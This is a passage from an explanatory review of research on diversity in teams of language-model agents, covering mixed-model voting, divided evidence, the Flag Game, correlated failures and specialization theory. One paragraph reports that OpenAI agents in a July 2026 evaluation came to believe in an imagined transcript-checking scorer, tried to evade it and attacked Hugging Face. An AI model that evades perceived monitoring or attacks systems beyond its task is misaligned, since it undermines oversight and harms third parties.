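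Chen and colleagues also report that variety per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven. Multiplied by group size, these figures give total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3. Each discussion produces one proposal whatever its size, so the figure per agent would have fallen to 0.44 even if group size had no effect. The four extra agents added almost no variety, but they did not make the proposals more alike. Within a single discussion, ideas became more varied over the rounds, although separate discussions of the same topic could still end in similar proposals.

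### Choosing models that work together

If a designer does mix models, the remaining choice is which ones. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, selected teams of three from eleven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their score combines average accuracy with two measures of difference. The first is based on Yule's Q, calculated from the shares of questions that both models (a), just one (b and c) or neither (d) get right:

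Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

Q is 0 when errors are independent and approaches 1 when they overlap heavily. The second measure compares the probabilities that two models assign to the answer options, so it can detect when they prefer different wrong answers.

Q can still make weak models look more diverse than they are. If each pair's disagreements are split evenly, Q is 0.89 for the earlier pair with 90% accuracy and 0.88 for the pair with 60% accuracy. The weaker pair therefore counts as slightly more complementary, even though its errors are more correlated. Teng and colleagues limit this effect by weighting the two measures of difference at only 0.13 and 0.05, compared with 1 for accuracy.

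With a combining rule trained on labelled questions, the selected teams averaged 75.5% over seven tests, compared with 74.7% for teams of the three most accurate models. Both methods chose the same team on four of the tests, so the whole gain came from the other three, where it averaged 1.9 points. On six further tests, the average gain was 0.3 points.

Using different models at all made a larger difference. A vote of three samples from the best model averaged 71.9%, about three points below the mixed team of the three most accurate models, which was ahead on all seven tests. A plain average of the three models' probabilities, which needs no training, did as well as the trained rule. Part of the mixed team's lead may come from how the answers were combined, since the mixed teams used each model's full probabilities, whereas random sampling can miss the answer to which a model assigns the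 highest probability. Comparing the teams with the best model's most probable answer would remove that advantage.

The most accurate models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma-2, also tended to resemble one another, while somewhat weaker ones such as GLM-4 were less similar to the rest. Taking these differences into account changed the team that Teng and colleagues' method selected in three cases. Each time, the method replaced only one strong model with a more complementary one and kept the other two.

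## Agents given different evidence and agents given the same bad input

An agent's errors depend on both the model it runs and what it reads. Two copies of one model can reach different conclusions about a company if one reads its annual report and the other reads news coverage. Three models from different developers can all give the same wrong date if they read the same misprinted document. A designer who wants agents to fail on different inputs can therefore vary the evidence, the models or both.

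Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, offer a simple model of what different evidence does. They split each agent's error into a part that comes from documents everyone reads and a part that comes from documents only that agent reads. Let w be the share of documents that everyone reads, and let S and P be the variances of the shared and private parts. If all the parts are independent, two agents' errors have a correlation of

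w²S / (w²S + (1 − w)²P).

The correlation is 1 if the agents read all the same documents and 0 if they have none in common. If they share half and S equals P, it is 0.5.

The formula leaves out errors that come from the model itself. Copies of one model have the same tendencies, so their errors can coincide even when they share no documents. Suppose the model's own errors add a third part with variance B. B is added to both the numerator and the denominator for copies, but only to the denominator for different models whose own errors are independent. The table gives the correlations when B, S and P are equal.

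| | All documents shared | Half shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Models with independent errors of their own | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |

In this example, changing the models alone has the same effect as splitting the evidence alone, and doing both removes the correlation. But an agent that reads fewer documents also has less information, and the formula does not account for this.

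### Four ways to present candidate answers

Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, measured this drawback in an experiment that varied both models and evidence. In his ensembles, several agents each produce a candidate answer, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the candidates and writes the final answer. He compared four conditions that differ in what Luna reads. The table shows results on 100 questions from MultiHopRAG, a test whose questions require facts from several documents. Two different models supplied the candidates, and Kim averaged the results over three such pairs.

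| Condition | What the final model reads | Accuracy compared with Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question without any candidates | 0 |
| Single-slot | One candidate, with the other slot marked as empty | −4.0 points |
| Duplicate | One candidate, repeated in every slot | −12.3 points |
| Multi-candidate | Candidates from different models | −3.0 points |

The same mixed team therefore gained 9.3 points over a repeated candidate and 1.0 point over a single candidate, but scored 3.0 points below Luna answering alone. Only the 9.3-point difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, and most of it comes from the harm done by repetition. Luna was 8.3 points less accurate when it was given the same answer twice than when it was given it once. A study whose only control was to repeat an answer, to hold the number of candidates constant, would have reported a large benefit from mixing models.

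Repetition is not always harmful. Kim also compared two panels of three models on 200 questions from another test, FRAMES. The original panel was Solar Mini4, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the stronger panel was Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| FRAMES accuracy | Original panel | Stronger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Single-slot | 45.2% | 55.3% |
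| Duplicate | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Multi-candidate | 41.5% | 62.0% |

Repeating an answer lowered accuracy by 6.3 points with the original panel and raised it by 3.3 points with the stronger one. In an exploratory breakdown of the original panel, repeating a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while repeating a right one raised it by 2.4. This would make sense if Luna counted a repeated answer as extra evidence, though Kim does not claim to have found the cause.

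The stronger panel beat Luna alone by 15.5 points, but Luna was not the panel's best model. In a separate evaluation with a different set-up, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 61.5% of FRAMES questions correctly on its own, almost matching the 62.0% for all three models together. The stronger panel was also allowed much more reasoning than the original, so the choice of models alone does not explain its lead.

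### Splitting the evidence and passing on short answers

To vary the evidence, Kim divided the Wikipedia material for each of 180 FRAMES questions into three packets. Copies of Qwen3.8-Flash each answered from one packet, and Luna received only their short answers. In the Direct condition, Luna read the material from all three packets itself. Compared with Direct, splitting lowered accuracy by 15.9 points on FRAMES and 13.3 points on MultiHopRAG. Using three answers based on different packets brought no measurable benefit over repeating one of those answers, as the differences of 1.9 and 0.1 points could be due to chance.

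The loss is easy to see in questions that combine several facts. Suppose the question is whether an architect was born before a certain bridge opened. One agent's packet contains the birth date and another's contains the opening date. Neither agent can answer, and if each passes on only a yes-or-no guess, the final model never receives the two dates. An agent that read both packets could easily answer the question.

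Kim then gave Luna the original evidence alongside the short answers.

| What the final model reads | FRAMES | MultiHopRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers only | 47.2% | 74.7% |
| Evidence only | 65.6% | 91.0% |
| Both | 65.7% | 80.7% |

Restoring the evidence recovered the whole loss on FRAMES and 6.0 of the 16.3 points lost on MultiHopRAG. Once Luna had the evidence, adding the other agents' answers did not improve its score on FRAMES and lowered it by about ten points on MultiHopRAG.

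These losses do not come from splitting alone. The agents that read the packets ran on a different model from the one that read everything in the Direct condition, and Kim did not test Luna in both roles. Two people checked 60 graded responses and found ten correct answers, all on FRAMES, that the automatic judge had rejected, so accuracy there may be higher than reported. The comparison with Direct applies only when one model can read all the evidence, not when there is too much of it or some of it is confidential.

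### Forecasts from divided documents

Li and colleagues found that dividing evidence among agents helped when the agents could explain their forecasts to one another. They used 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents. Their system, InfoDelphi, runs three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. All three read the half of the documents most relevant to the question, and the system divides the rest among them, so with 30 documents each agent reads 20. Each agent makes a forecast and gives its reasons, reads the other agents' reasons, and forecasts again. InfoDelphi then averages the forecasts, giving more weight to those further from 50%.

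| Version | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InfoDelphi | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Private documents dealt out at random | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| All documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| No discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Agents exchange forecasts without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| Ordinary debate, all documents shared | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| One agent with all documents | 0.216 | 69.9% |

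InfoDelphi beats ordinary debate by 0.024, but the two systems also combine forecasts differently. The effect of splitting the evidence alone is 0.015, measured against a version of InfoDelphi in which every agent reads all of it. Sharing reasons mattered more, since the score worsened by 0.033 without them.

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, agents who exchanged only probabilities did no better than agents who had no discussion. Li and colleagues argue that such exchanges cannot give agents information about the outcome. That is not true in general, because a forecast of 1% from an agent that has read different documents is informative.

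When agents share their reasons, one with better evidence can correct the others. In one example, three agents forecast whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to the sale of a digital token called Monad. Two had read about a record-breaking, oversubscribed sale and put the probability at 97% and 93%. The third had a page from the exchange Coinbase that showed commitments of about $276 million, and it forecast 1%. A majority vote on these forecasts would have been wrong, but after reading the third agent's reasons, the other two also lowered their forecasts to 1%.

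The size of the benefit is uncertain. The score of 0.178 seems to come from a favourable run, because the same system averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The 0.015 gained by splitting could be partly luck. The researchers meant to collect only documents from before each question was settled, but on a question about another token sale, one agent cited a Polymarket page that already showed the outcome. If other questions had similar leaks, part of the benefit may also come from an agent noticing the answer and telling the rest.

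Agents given different documents may still have the same evidence. On a question about whether Israel would strike Iran by the end of November 2025, each agent's private documents reported the same strikes from June. All three agents put the probability at 98% before the discussion and at least 99.5% after it, but the market resolved to "no". Li and colleagues suspect that the agents had misread which strikes would count. More articles about the June strikes made them more confident without correcting that mistake.

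All of InfoDelphi's teams consist of copies of one model. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* also tested groups whose members had different information. Discussion reduced error (log loss) in groups of different models by 0.022, about the same as the 0.020 reduction when all members had the same information, though the 0.022 reduction was not statistically significant. Groups of copies again did not improve, unlike those in InfoDelphi. However, the extra information had not significantly improved individual forecasts, so members may have had little useful information to pool. The experiment therefore does not show whether splitting evidence among agents helps when the evidence is useful.

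### The Flag Game

In some tasks, no agent can see all the evidence. In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study from NTT Research and Harvard University, groups of agents had to identify one of 28 national flags. Each agent saw a randomly chosen piece covering one sixteenth of the flag. The agents exchanged guesses, usually with a one-sentence reason, and then guessed again. They talked in pairs, broadcast their guesses to everyone, or reported to a manager that could not see any of the flag.

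Agents did better when they gave more weight to what others said. In broadcast games, accuracy was 54% when agents were prompted to rely mostly on their own piece of evidence and 81% when they were prompted to treat the others' guesses as strong evidence. When agents talked in pairs, the best prompt was one that encouraged slightly less trust than the strongest, because agents that trusted their partners too much also spread wrong guesses. Following others hurts when everyone has the same evidence, but here it lets an agent with an uninformative piece use what others have seen.

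Pavlova and Tanaka tested how far one agent's evidence can spread through a team. In one game, only two of the eight agents guessed right at the end. They replayed it several times with the same sequence of conversations, each time giving one agent a piece that clearly identified the flag. When the best-placed agent got that piece, all eight guessed right. When any one of three other agents got it, only three did. An agent's unique evidence may therefore help the team little if that agent speaks too late or to too few others. Each of these results comes from a single game, but the average over ten games also improved when the best-placed agent received the informative piece.

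Larger groups held more evidence but did not always use it better. In groups of 4 to 128 GPT-4o agents that talked in pairs, average accuracy peaked at 16 agents. With four agents, between 26% and 34% of games ended in agreement on the wrong country, depending on the threshold for agreement. With 128 agents, no games ended in agreement on the wrong country, but 57% to 60% ended with the group split between rival answers. The share of games that ended in agreement on the right country fell from about half with four agents to about two fifths with 128.

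The Yemeni flag shows how such splits arise. It has red, white and black stripes, while Austria's has a white stripe between two red ones. A piece with some black rules out Austria, but an agent that sees only red and white may settle on Austria. If a piece makes an agent sure of a particular answer with probability a, the probability that no agent in a group of N receives such a piece is (1 − a)^N. In one of Pavlova and Tanaka's examples, a is about 0.29 for the right flag and 0.16 for its rival. A quarter of four-agent groups then have no agent that is sure of the right flag. Almost every group of 16 has at least one, but 94% also have an agent that is sure of the rival. Neither persuades the other, and agents with ambiguous pieces keep hearing both answers.

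This explains why agents go from agreeing on a wrong answer to splitting, but it does not fully explain why accuracy peaks. The model's average accuracy has no peak when the probabilities are fixed. It peaks only when Pavlova and Tanaka use the mixture of evidence measured in each game, and then at 32 agents rather than 16.

Mixing models also helped. In broadcast games with eight agents, the best teams combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The two models were about equally accurate alone, but GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece it had seen, while GPT-5.4's more often did not. GPT-5.4 was better, however, at considering countries that fitted its own piece when other agents' reports conflicted with that piece. Pavlova and Tanaka suggest that these strengths complement each other. They show the mixed teams' advantage in a chart but do not state its size. They also played only 30 games for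 each combination of team and prompt, so small differences between the teams could be due to chance.

Accuracy also depended on which model filled which role. With the same observers, GPT-5.4 managers were right in 57% of games and GPT-4o managers in about 48%. Shaw's article for NTT Research, *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, reports that a GPT-5.4 manager with GPT-4o observers gave the best result. NTT Research's press release, *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), presents the advantage of mixed teams as a lesson for businesses, but the paper itself warns against drawing conclusions about deployed agents from the game. The game also has no condition in which every agent sees the same piece, so it does not measure how much a team gains from different evidence.

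### What adjusting for difficulty removes

Different models can also fail together without reading the same documents, as the raw error correlations in multiple-choice tests show. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) examines how much of this shared failure is due to hard questions. The paper is one of two working papers from the research site Future Shock. Neither has been peer-reviewed, and both report results that did not match the papers' own predictions or meet their criteria.

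The first part of the study covers 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median agreement between models was 0.498 on CAPA, Goel and colleagues' measure of how far agreement exceeds what accuracy alone would produce. Zinner then fitted a standard model from educational testing. In this model, the probability that a language model with ability t answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − b))),

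where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong from weak models. He used the fitted model to remove the effect of difficulty, then measured how strongly the remaining errors of two models were correlated. The median was −0.018.

Zinner concludes that shared difficulty can explain most of the joint failures, so high agreement alone does not prove that models share a hidden defect. The figures 0.498 and −0.018 measure different things, so they do not show a drop in a single quantity. The pairwise results cover only about 4% of possible pairs, because most models had not answered enough of the same questions.

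Adjusting for question difficulty removes much of what matters to someone who relies on the team, because the team still fails when its agents fail together on hard questions. In Eckhardt and Lee's model of independently written programs, a perfect adjustment for difficulty would leave no correlation, even in cases where voting does not reduce failures.

The adjustment also doesn't reliably distinguish hard questions from blind spots that all the models share, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same false claim, they all get a question about it wrong and the question counts as difficult, even if a person could easily look up the answer.

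The adjusted figure is more useful for deciding what to change. If little correlation remains, replacing a model with an equally capable one from the same pool will probably not reduce joint failures much. A designer would do better to find stronger agents, give them better evidence or send the hard questions to people. Even when the median is near zero, particular pairs may fail together more or less often than difficulty predicts.

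To avoid the gaps in the older data, Zinner also put 1,500 new questions to ten models. After the adjustment, a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093) remained between model families. The groups of models that failed on similar questions hardly matched the groups made by the same developer. On a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one, the match was 0.012 in the older data and −0.071 in the new, so a designer cannot work out how many independent members a team has by counting developers.

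He had also predicted that changing the source of the evidence would reduce joint failures more than replacing one of the models. Two tests contradicted this, with differences of −0.460 and −0.150 and intervals that excluded zero. Because the replacement could also change the provider and settings, the tests do not establish that the model itself made the difference. They are still evidence against assuming that a second source will always help more than a second model.

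### When every agent receives the same bad input

A few agents can spread a false belief to a whole group. Pavlova and Tanaka describe how this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an evaluation. After reading a research paper about the test, a few agents concluded that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify solutions that did not use the intended weakness. No such check existed, but the belief spread through the agents' message board, and their effort to evade the imagined check helped motivate the attack.

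In Zinner's experiments, giving models the same false evidence had a modest effect in an older group of models, though the data were limited. Results in a newer group were compatible with no effect. A severe shared conflict between instructions did far more damage, making joint failure about 4.3 times as common (interval 3.4 to 5.9). This was a deliberate stress test, so the figure does not measure how often such conflicts arise in practice.

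The second working paper, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026), isolates the effect of sharing an error. Eight model services received records containing mistakes, in tasks such as arithmetic and data extraction. In one condition, all eight received the same corrupted version of a record. In the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same pool. A service succeeded only if it flagged the mistake, located it and supplied the exact correction in the required format.

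| Share of 1,677 items | Separately drawn errors | Same error for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of a service | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| At least four of the eight fail | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| All eight fail | 4.59% | 6.98% |

When the eight services shared the same error instead of each getting a separately drawn one, the average failure rate barely changed, but the number of items on which all eight failed rose from 77 to 117. If the services had failed independently at the average rate of 59.23%, all eight would have failed on at most 1.5% of items. With separately drawn errors, all eight failed three times as often as that, partly because some items are harder than others and partly because separate random draws can produce the same error. Sharing the error raised the rate by a further 2.4 percentage points.

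The study did not meet all of its own criteria for a confirmed result. Its main analysis weighted the items differently from the published plan, and it skipped a check on the calibration data that it would have failed. Zinner also compared the cases where all eight services failed after the main analysis. The measure of success is strict, so a service could give the right final answer and still fail because it did not supply the required correction. For final answers, the increase in dependence between the services was smaller and could be due to chance.

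If the result holds, the harm from a shared error depends on how many agents have to catch it. A system that needs only one of the eight services to supply the correction would have missed about 50% more items when the error was the same for all. A system that needs at least five would have done slightly better with a shared error, because four or more services failed on a smaller share of items.

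## Dividing work among agents that behave differently

In the teams described so far, every member worked on the same question, but many teams divide a job among their agents. One agent might search company filings while another reads the news, or one might write a program while another writes its tests. These agents have to behave differently even if they are copies of one model, because two agents that do the same part leave the other part undone. Whether this difference helps depends mainly on how the agents' contributions combine.

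### How the reward combines effort

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out when a team of equally capable agents can get a higher reward by behaving differently from one another. In their model, each agent has one unit of effort to divide among several tasks. A task rule turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and a team rule combines the scores into one reward. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward the team can get when each agent may divide its effort differently, minus the best it can get when all agents must divide their effort the same way.

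Suppose two agents share two tasks, and the reward equals the lower of the two task scores. Identical agents do best when each splits its effort equally between the tasks. The table compares these agents with two specialists that take one task each.

| A task's score is | Identical agents, half on each task | Specialists, one task each |
|---|---|---|
| The largest contribution | 1/2 | 1 |
| The average contribution | 1/2 | 1/2 |
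| The smallest contribution | 1/2 | 0 |

When two agents search two archives, the largest contribution to each search counts. Identical agents would both search the same half of each archive, while specialists would search both archives completely. Sorting two piles of invoices is closer to the average rule, since the work adds up no matter who does it. The smallest contribution counts when two reviewers must each read both of two contracts, because a reviewer who reads only one leaves the other without its second reading. Specialists would score 0, but the heterogeneity gain is zero rather than negative, because agents that are free to differ can still act alike.

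If agents can't divide their effort, identical agents must both choose the same task, and the other task scores 0. Specialists still score 1 under the largest-contribution rule and 1/2 under the average rule, so behaving differently now helps under both.

The benefit of specialization also depends on how the team is rewarded. If the reward is the higher of the two task scores, identical agents can both work on one task and score 1, so specializing adds nothing. If the reward is the average of the two scores, and each task's score is the largest contribution any agent makes to it, specialists again score 1 but identical agents score 1/2. With M tasks, at least M agents and effort that can be divided among tasks, the gain from specializing under this second rule is (M − 1)/M, or 3/4 for four tasks.

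### The curvature condition

Amir and colleagues extend these examples to a general condition on the shape of the rules. A task rule is Schur-convex if shifting effort from an agent that contributes less to one that contributes more, with total effort fixed, never lowers the task's score. It is Schur-concave if such a shift never raises the score. For instance, if a rule squares each agent's effort and adds the results, two half-efforts give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and one full effort gives 1, so concentrating the effort in one agent scores higher. If the rule adds square roots instead, two half-efforts give about 1.41 and one full effort gives 1, so sharing the effort scores higher.

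When every task rule is Schur-concave, the heterogeneity gain is zero. Any plan can be changed so that every agent puts the team's average effort into each task. This keeps the total effort on each task the same and every agent within its budget. No task's score falls, so identical agents can do at least as well as the original team.

When every task rule is strictly Schur-convex and the reward rises with each task's score, specialists do strictly better than identical agents. A designer can start from a plan for identical agents and raise the scores by keeping the total effort on each task the same but concentrating it in as few agents as possible. The only possible exception is when the best plan for identical agents already puts everyone on a single task.

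Specialists may have no advantage over identical agents when the team rule rewards uneven scores across tasks. If the tasks' scores always have the same sum and the team rule is strictly Schur-convex, the best plan is for all agents to put all their effort into the same task, which identical agents can also do. Specialists can therefore help most when each task's score is higher if the effort on it comes from fewer agents, and the team rule rewards even scores across tasks.

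Some jobs that seem to call for specialists don't benefit from them. In one version of the Colonel Blotto game, several colonels distribute troops over battlefields against a fixed opponent. The team wins a battlefield if its total force there is larger than the opponent's. It makes no difference which colonel sends the troops, so colonels with different plans have no advantage over colonels with the same plan.

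### What the agents learned

The condition describes the best possible plans, which agents may not find. Amir and colleagues therefore trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. In some teams each agent had its own neural network, while in others all agents shared one. In the game with two agents, two tasks and divisible effort, the gain from separate networks over a shared one was 0.504 under the largest-contribution rule, 0.000 under the average rule and −0.002 under the smallest-contribution rule, close to the predicted 0.5, 0 and 0. With indivisible effort, the gains matched the predicted 1, 0.5 and 0 exactly.

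The pattern mostly held in simulations where agents had to move around. In one, the reward depended on how close the nearest agent was to the worse-served of two goals. Agents that shared a network moved to the midpoint between the goals, while those with separate networks took one goal each, for a gain of 0.21. In a football drill, where the rules formed only part of the reward, separate networks helped with the two combinations of rules for which the theory predicts a gain and made practically no difference with the two others tested. A game of tag gave a less clear result for one combination, where the theory predicts a gain but the measured gain of 0.36 had a standard deviation of 1.44 across nine runs.

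Teams with separate networks scored slightly lower on average when the reward required all agents to go to the same goal, because they took longer to learn to act alike.

Amir and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that adjusts the reward to maximize the advantage of separate networks. It arrived at Schur-convex task rules and a Schur-concave team rule, as the theory predicts, even when it started from the opposite combination.

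Agents that share a network can still specialise. When Amir and colleagues let such agents sense one another's positions, the agents learned to pursue different goals, and the advantage of separate networks shrank as the sensing range grew. A designer of language-model agents can presumably get the same effect by telling each copy which part of the job to do. The theory thus gives a reason to assign agents different jobs, but not to use different models. If one model is better at one of the jobs, that is a separate reason to use it there, which the theory doesn't cover because it assumes equal ability.

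### Problem solvers that take turns

Agents can also share work by taking turns to improve the same solution. Hong and Page (2004) argue in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals at such work. They summarised the result as "diversity trumps ability".

In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent has three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11, and tries them in that order. It moves whenever a step leads to a higher value and stops when none of the three does. The next agent starts from that point, and the team continues until no member can find a higher value. Averaged over 50 trials, teams of the ten best agents reached a value of 92.56, and teams of ten randomly chosen agents reached 94.53. When agents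 could have step lengths of up to 20, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08.

A team gets stuck only at a point where every member is stuck. A random agent has a one-in-four chance of having any particular step length from 1 to 12, so ten random agents together cover an average of about 11.3 of the 12. The best agents are more alike, so a team of them probably leaves more step lengths untried. When Hong and Page doubled team size to twenty agents, the random team's lead fell from 1.97 to 0.94.

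The simulation's measure of diversity is less informative. It compares two agents' step lengths position by position, so an agent with steps 5, 6 and 9 counts as completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6, even though both get stuck at the same points.

A smaller example shows how a weaker agent can help. Four designs are worth 40, 60, 80 and 100, and a search is equally likely to start from any of them. Agent P can turn the designs worth 40 and 60 into the one worth 80, but cannot improve that one. Agent Q can only turn the design worth 80 into the one worth 100.

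| Team | Average value reached |
|---|---|
| P alone | 85 |
| Q alone | 75 |
| Two copies of P | 85 |
| P and Q | 100 |

Hong and Page's theorem generalises this example. It assumes that no agent ever replaces a solution with a worse one, that no agent always finds the best solution, that for every solution except the best, at least one agent can improve it, and that one type of agent performs better alone than all the others. Then, with probability one, there are a team size and a larger pool size for which a random team outperforms a team of the same size made up of the pool's best agents.

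The proof first shows that, for every solution short of the best, a large enough random team will contain someone who can improve it, so the team always reaches the best solution. It then shows that a large enough pool will contain enough copies of the single best type to fill the team of the best, which therefore gets stuck wherever that type does. Hong and Page acknowledge that this team's members are identical only because the proof assumes a finite set of solutions. They write that in a more general version the members are merely similar.

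This result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that agents get stuck in different places, since otherwise changing agents would not restart the search. The second is that they recognise a better solution when they see one. If P and Q could not tell that the design worth 100 was better than the one worth 80, they might discard Q's improvement, and the team would need a judge that meets the threshold for choosing among drafts. Agents come close to meeting this second condition when they write programs with reliable tests, but not when they write essays or forecasts.

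### The dispute over the theorem

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), calls Hong and Page's arguments fundamentally flawed and presents their paper as an example of the misuse of mathematics. The theorem proves less than its slogan suggests. Its assumptions guarantee that a large random team can improve any imperfect solution, and its conclusion compares that team with copies of one agent known to get stuck. It gives no required size for the team or the pool, so a designer cannot use it to predict whether five varied agents will beat the five best.

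In defence of the result, the simulation does not depend on copies, because no two of its ten best agents use the same step lengths in the same order. Page's *Making the Difference* also attributes the benefit to how problem-solving tools combine, rather than to spreading risk over several people. P and Q are an example, because Q's one improvement is far more useful after P has reached the right starting point.

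But ability can make little difference in the simulation. The values of neighbouring points are unrelated, so a skilled agent has no pattern to exploit. In one run that Hong and Page describe as representative, the best agent alone scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3, so choosing a team at random adds variety with very little loss of skill. In the votes among language models, the weaker members were often much further behind the best.

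Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated and analysed the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does. The theorem is best read as a proof that such cases can exist.

### Language-model agents in multi-step work

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested when a team of language-model agents does better than one agent on multi-step tasks. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six tests. In the main comparison, every agent in a team ran on the same model.

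They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or voting. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned work and checked the results. The agents in decentralised teams debated with each other, and hybrid teams had a coordinator but also let the other agents communicate directly. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

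| Test | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
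| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Only financial analysis gained much. A single agent searched for news of a merger, then looked at company filings, and kept moving between sources without covering enough of them. In a centralised team, one agent researched news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations, and the coordinator merged their findings. As with the two archives, each line of research needs one agent to cover it well.

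PlanCraft shows the opposite case. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, then a third did the crafting. The first two had nothing useful to do, and their messages used up part of the team's budget.

Such messages generally added turns. A single agent took about 7 turns per task on average, centralised teams about 28 and hybrid teams about 44. Kim and colleagues say that they gave all systems the same budget of reasoning tokens, the units of text that models process. But a single agent and a centralised team had almost the same success rate, and the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token. The teams therefore seem to have used more tokens overall, which would bias the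 comparison in their favour.

### How far the pattern generalises

From these results, Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding. However, the coefficient for extra agents helping less when one agent already does well does not pass their strictest statistical check (p = 0.105), which allows for the results coming from only six tests. The coefficient that does pass relates a single agent's success to success in general. Workbench is also an exception to the rule, because decentralised teams did slightly better there even though a single agent succeeded on 62.9% of tasks.

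Chance may also explain part of the pattern. If a single agent's score is high partly by luck, a team that is just as good will probably score lower. This matters most for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each system attempted only 20 tasks and the typical margin of error was about 20 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues' formula chose the best arrangement for 87% of the cases they held back when fitting it. But when they applied it to three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three. Centralised or decentralised teams did best, with success rates of 48% to 50%, compared with 34% to 45% for single agents. The general lesson about dividing work seems safer to rely on than the formula.

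None of the six tests involved a user who takes part in the work. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out this gap and concludes that anyone who proposes a multi-agent design for serving users should have to show that it helps.

### Mixing models in these teams

Kim and colleagues also tried 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. They compared each one with a team made up only of its stronger model.

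| Kind of team | Mixed teams tested | Average difference from the uniform team | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 7 | −12.6 points | −20 to −1 |
| Decentralised | 6 | +2.0 points | −6 to +6 |

Twelve of the 13 teams paired a strong model with a weaker one from the same company, such as GPT-5 with GPT-5-nano. These comparisons mostly measure how much performance drops when a weak agent replaces a strong one. Only one team combined models from different companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro coordinating agents that ran on GPT-5. It succeeded on 17% of tasks, which was the worst result and 20 points below its single-model counterpart. One team is little evidence about mixing in general, but its result doesn't support the advice to combine models from different companies.

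The two-point gain in decentralised teams is also weak evidence. With 100 tasks, it could easily be due to chance, and Kim and colleagues attribute it largely to the stronger model. One of their baselines is also uncertain, because the paper gives two different figures for it. A centralised team with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as coordinator and Sonnet 4.5 as workers succeeded on 42% of tasks, which is one point below the uniform Sonnet 4.5 team in the paper's table of mixed teams but ten points above it in a chart.

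The stronger model's role in the team may have mattered. For all three companies' models, a centralised team did better with a weak coordinator and strong workers than with the roles reversed, though only by 2 to 5 points.

### Chains in which every step must succeed

Crafting an item or repairing a program often requires a series of steps, each dependent on the one before it. In Steiner's classification, this is a conjunctive task. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole series succeeds 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9% of the time.

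A second agent can help if it attempts the same step. Suppose two agents attempt each step and a perfect check accepts a correct result from either. The step then fails only when both agents fail. The table shows how the benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors.

| Agents at each step | One step succeeds | All ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 59.9% |
| Two, independent errors | 99.75% | 97.5% |
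| Two, ρ = 0.5 | 97.4% | 76.6% |
| Two, always err together | 95% | 59.9% |

Variety helps here because it stops both agents from failing at the same step. It helps only if there is also a check that can identify the correct result. Kim and colleagues' independent teams had no such check, and their average success rate was 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for a single agent.

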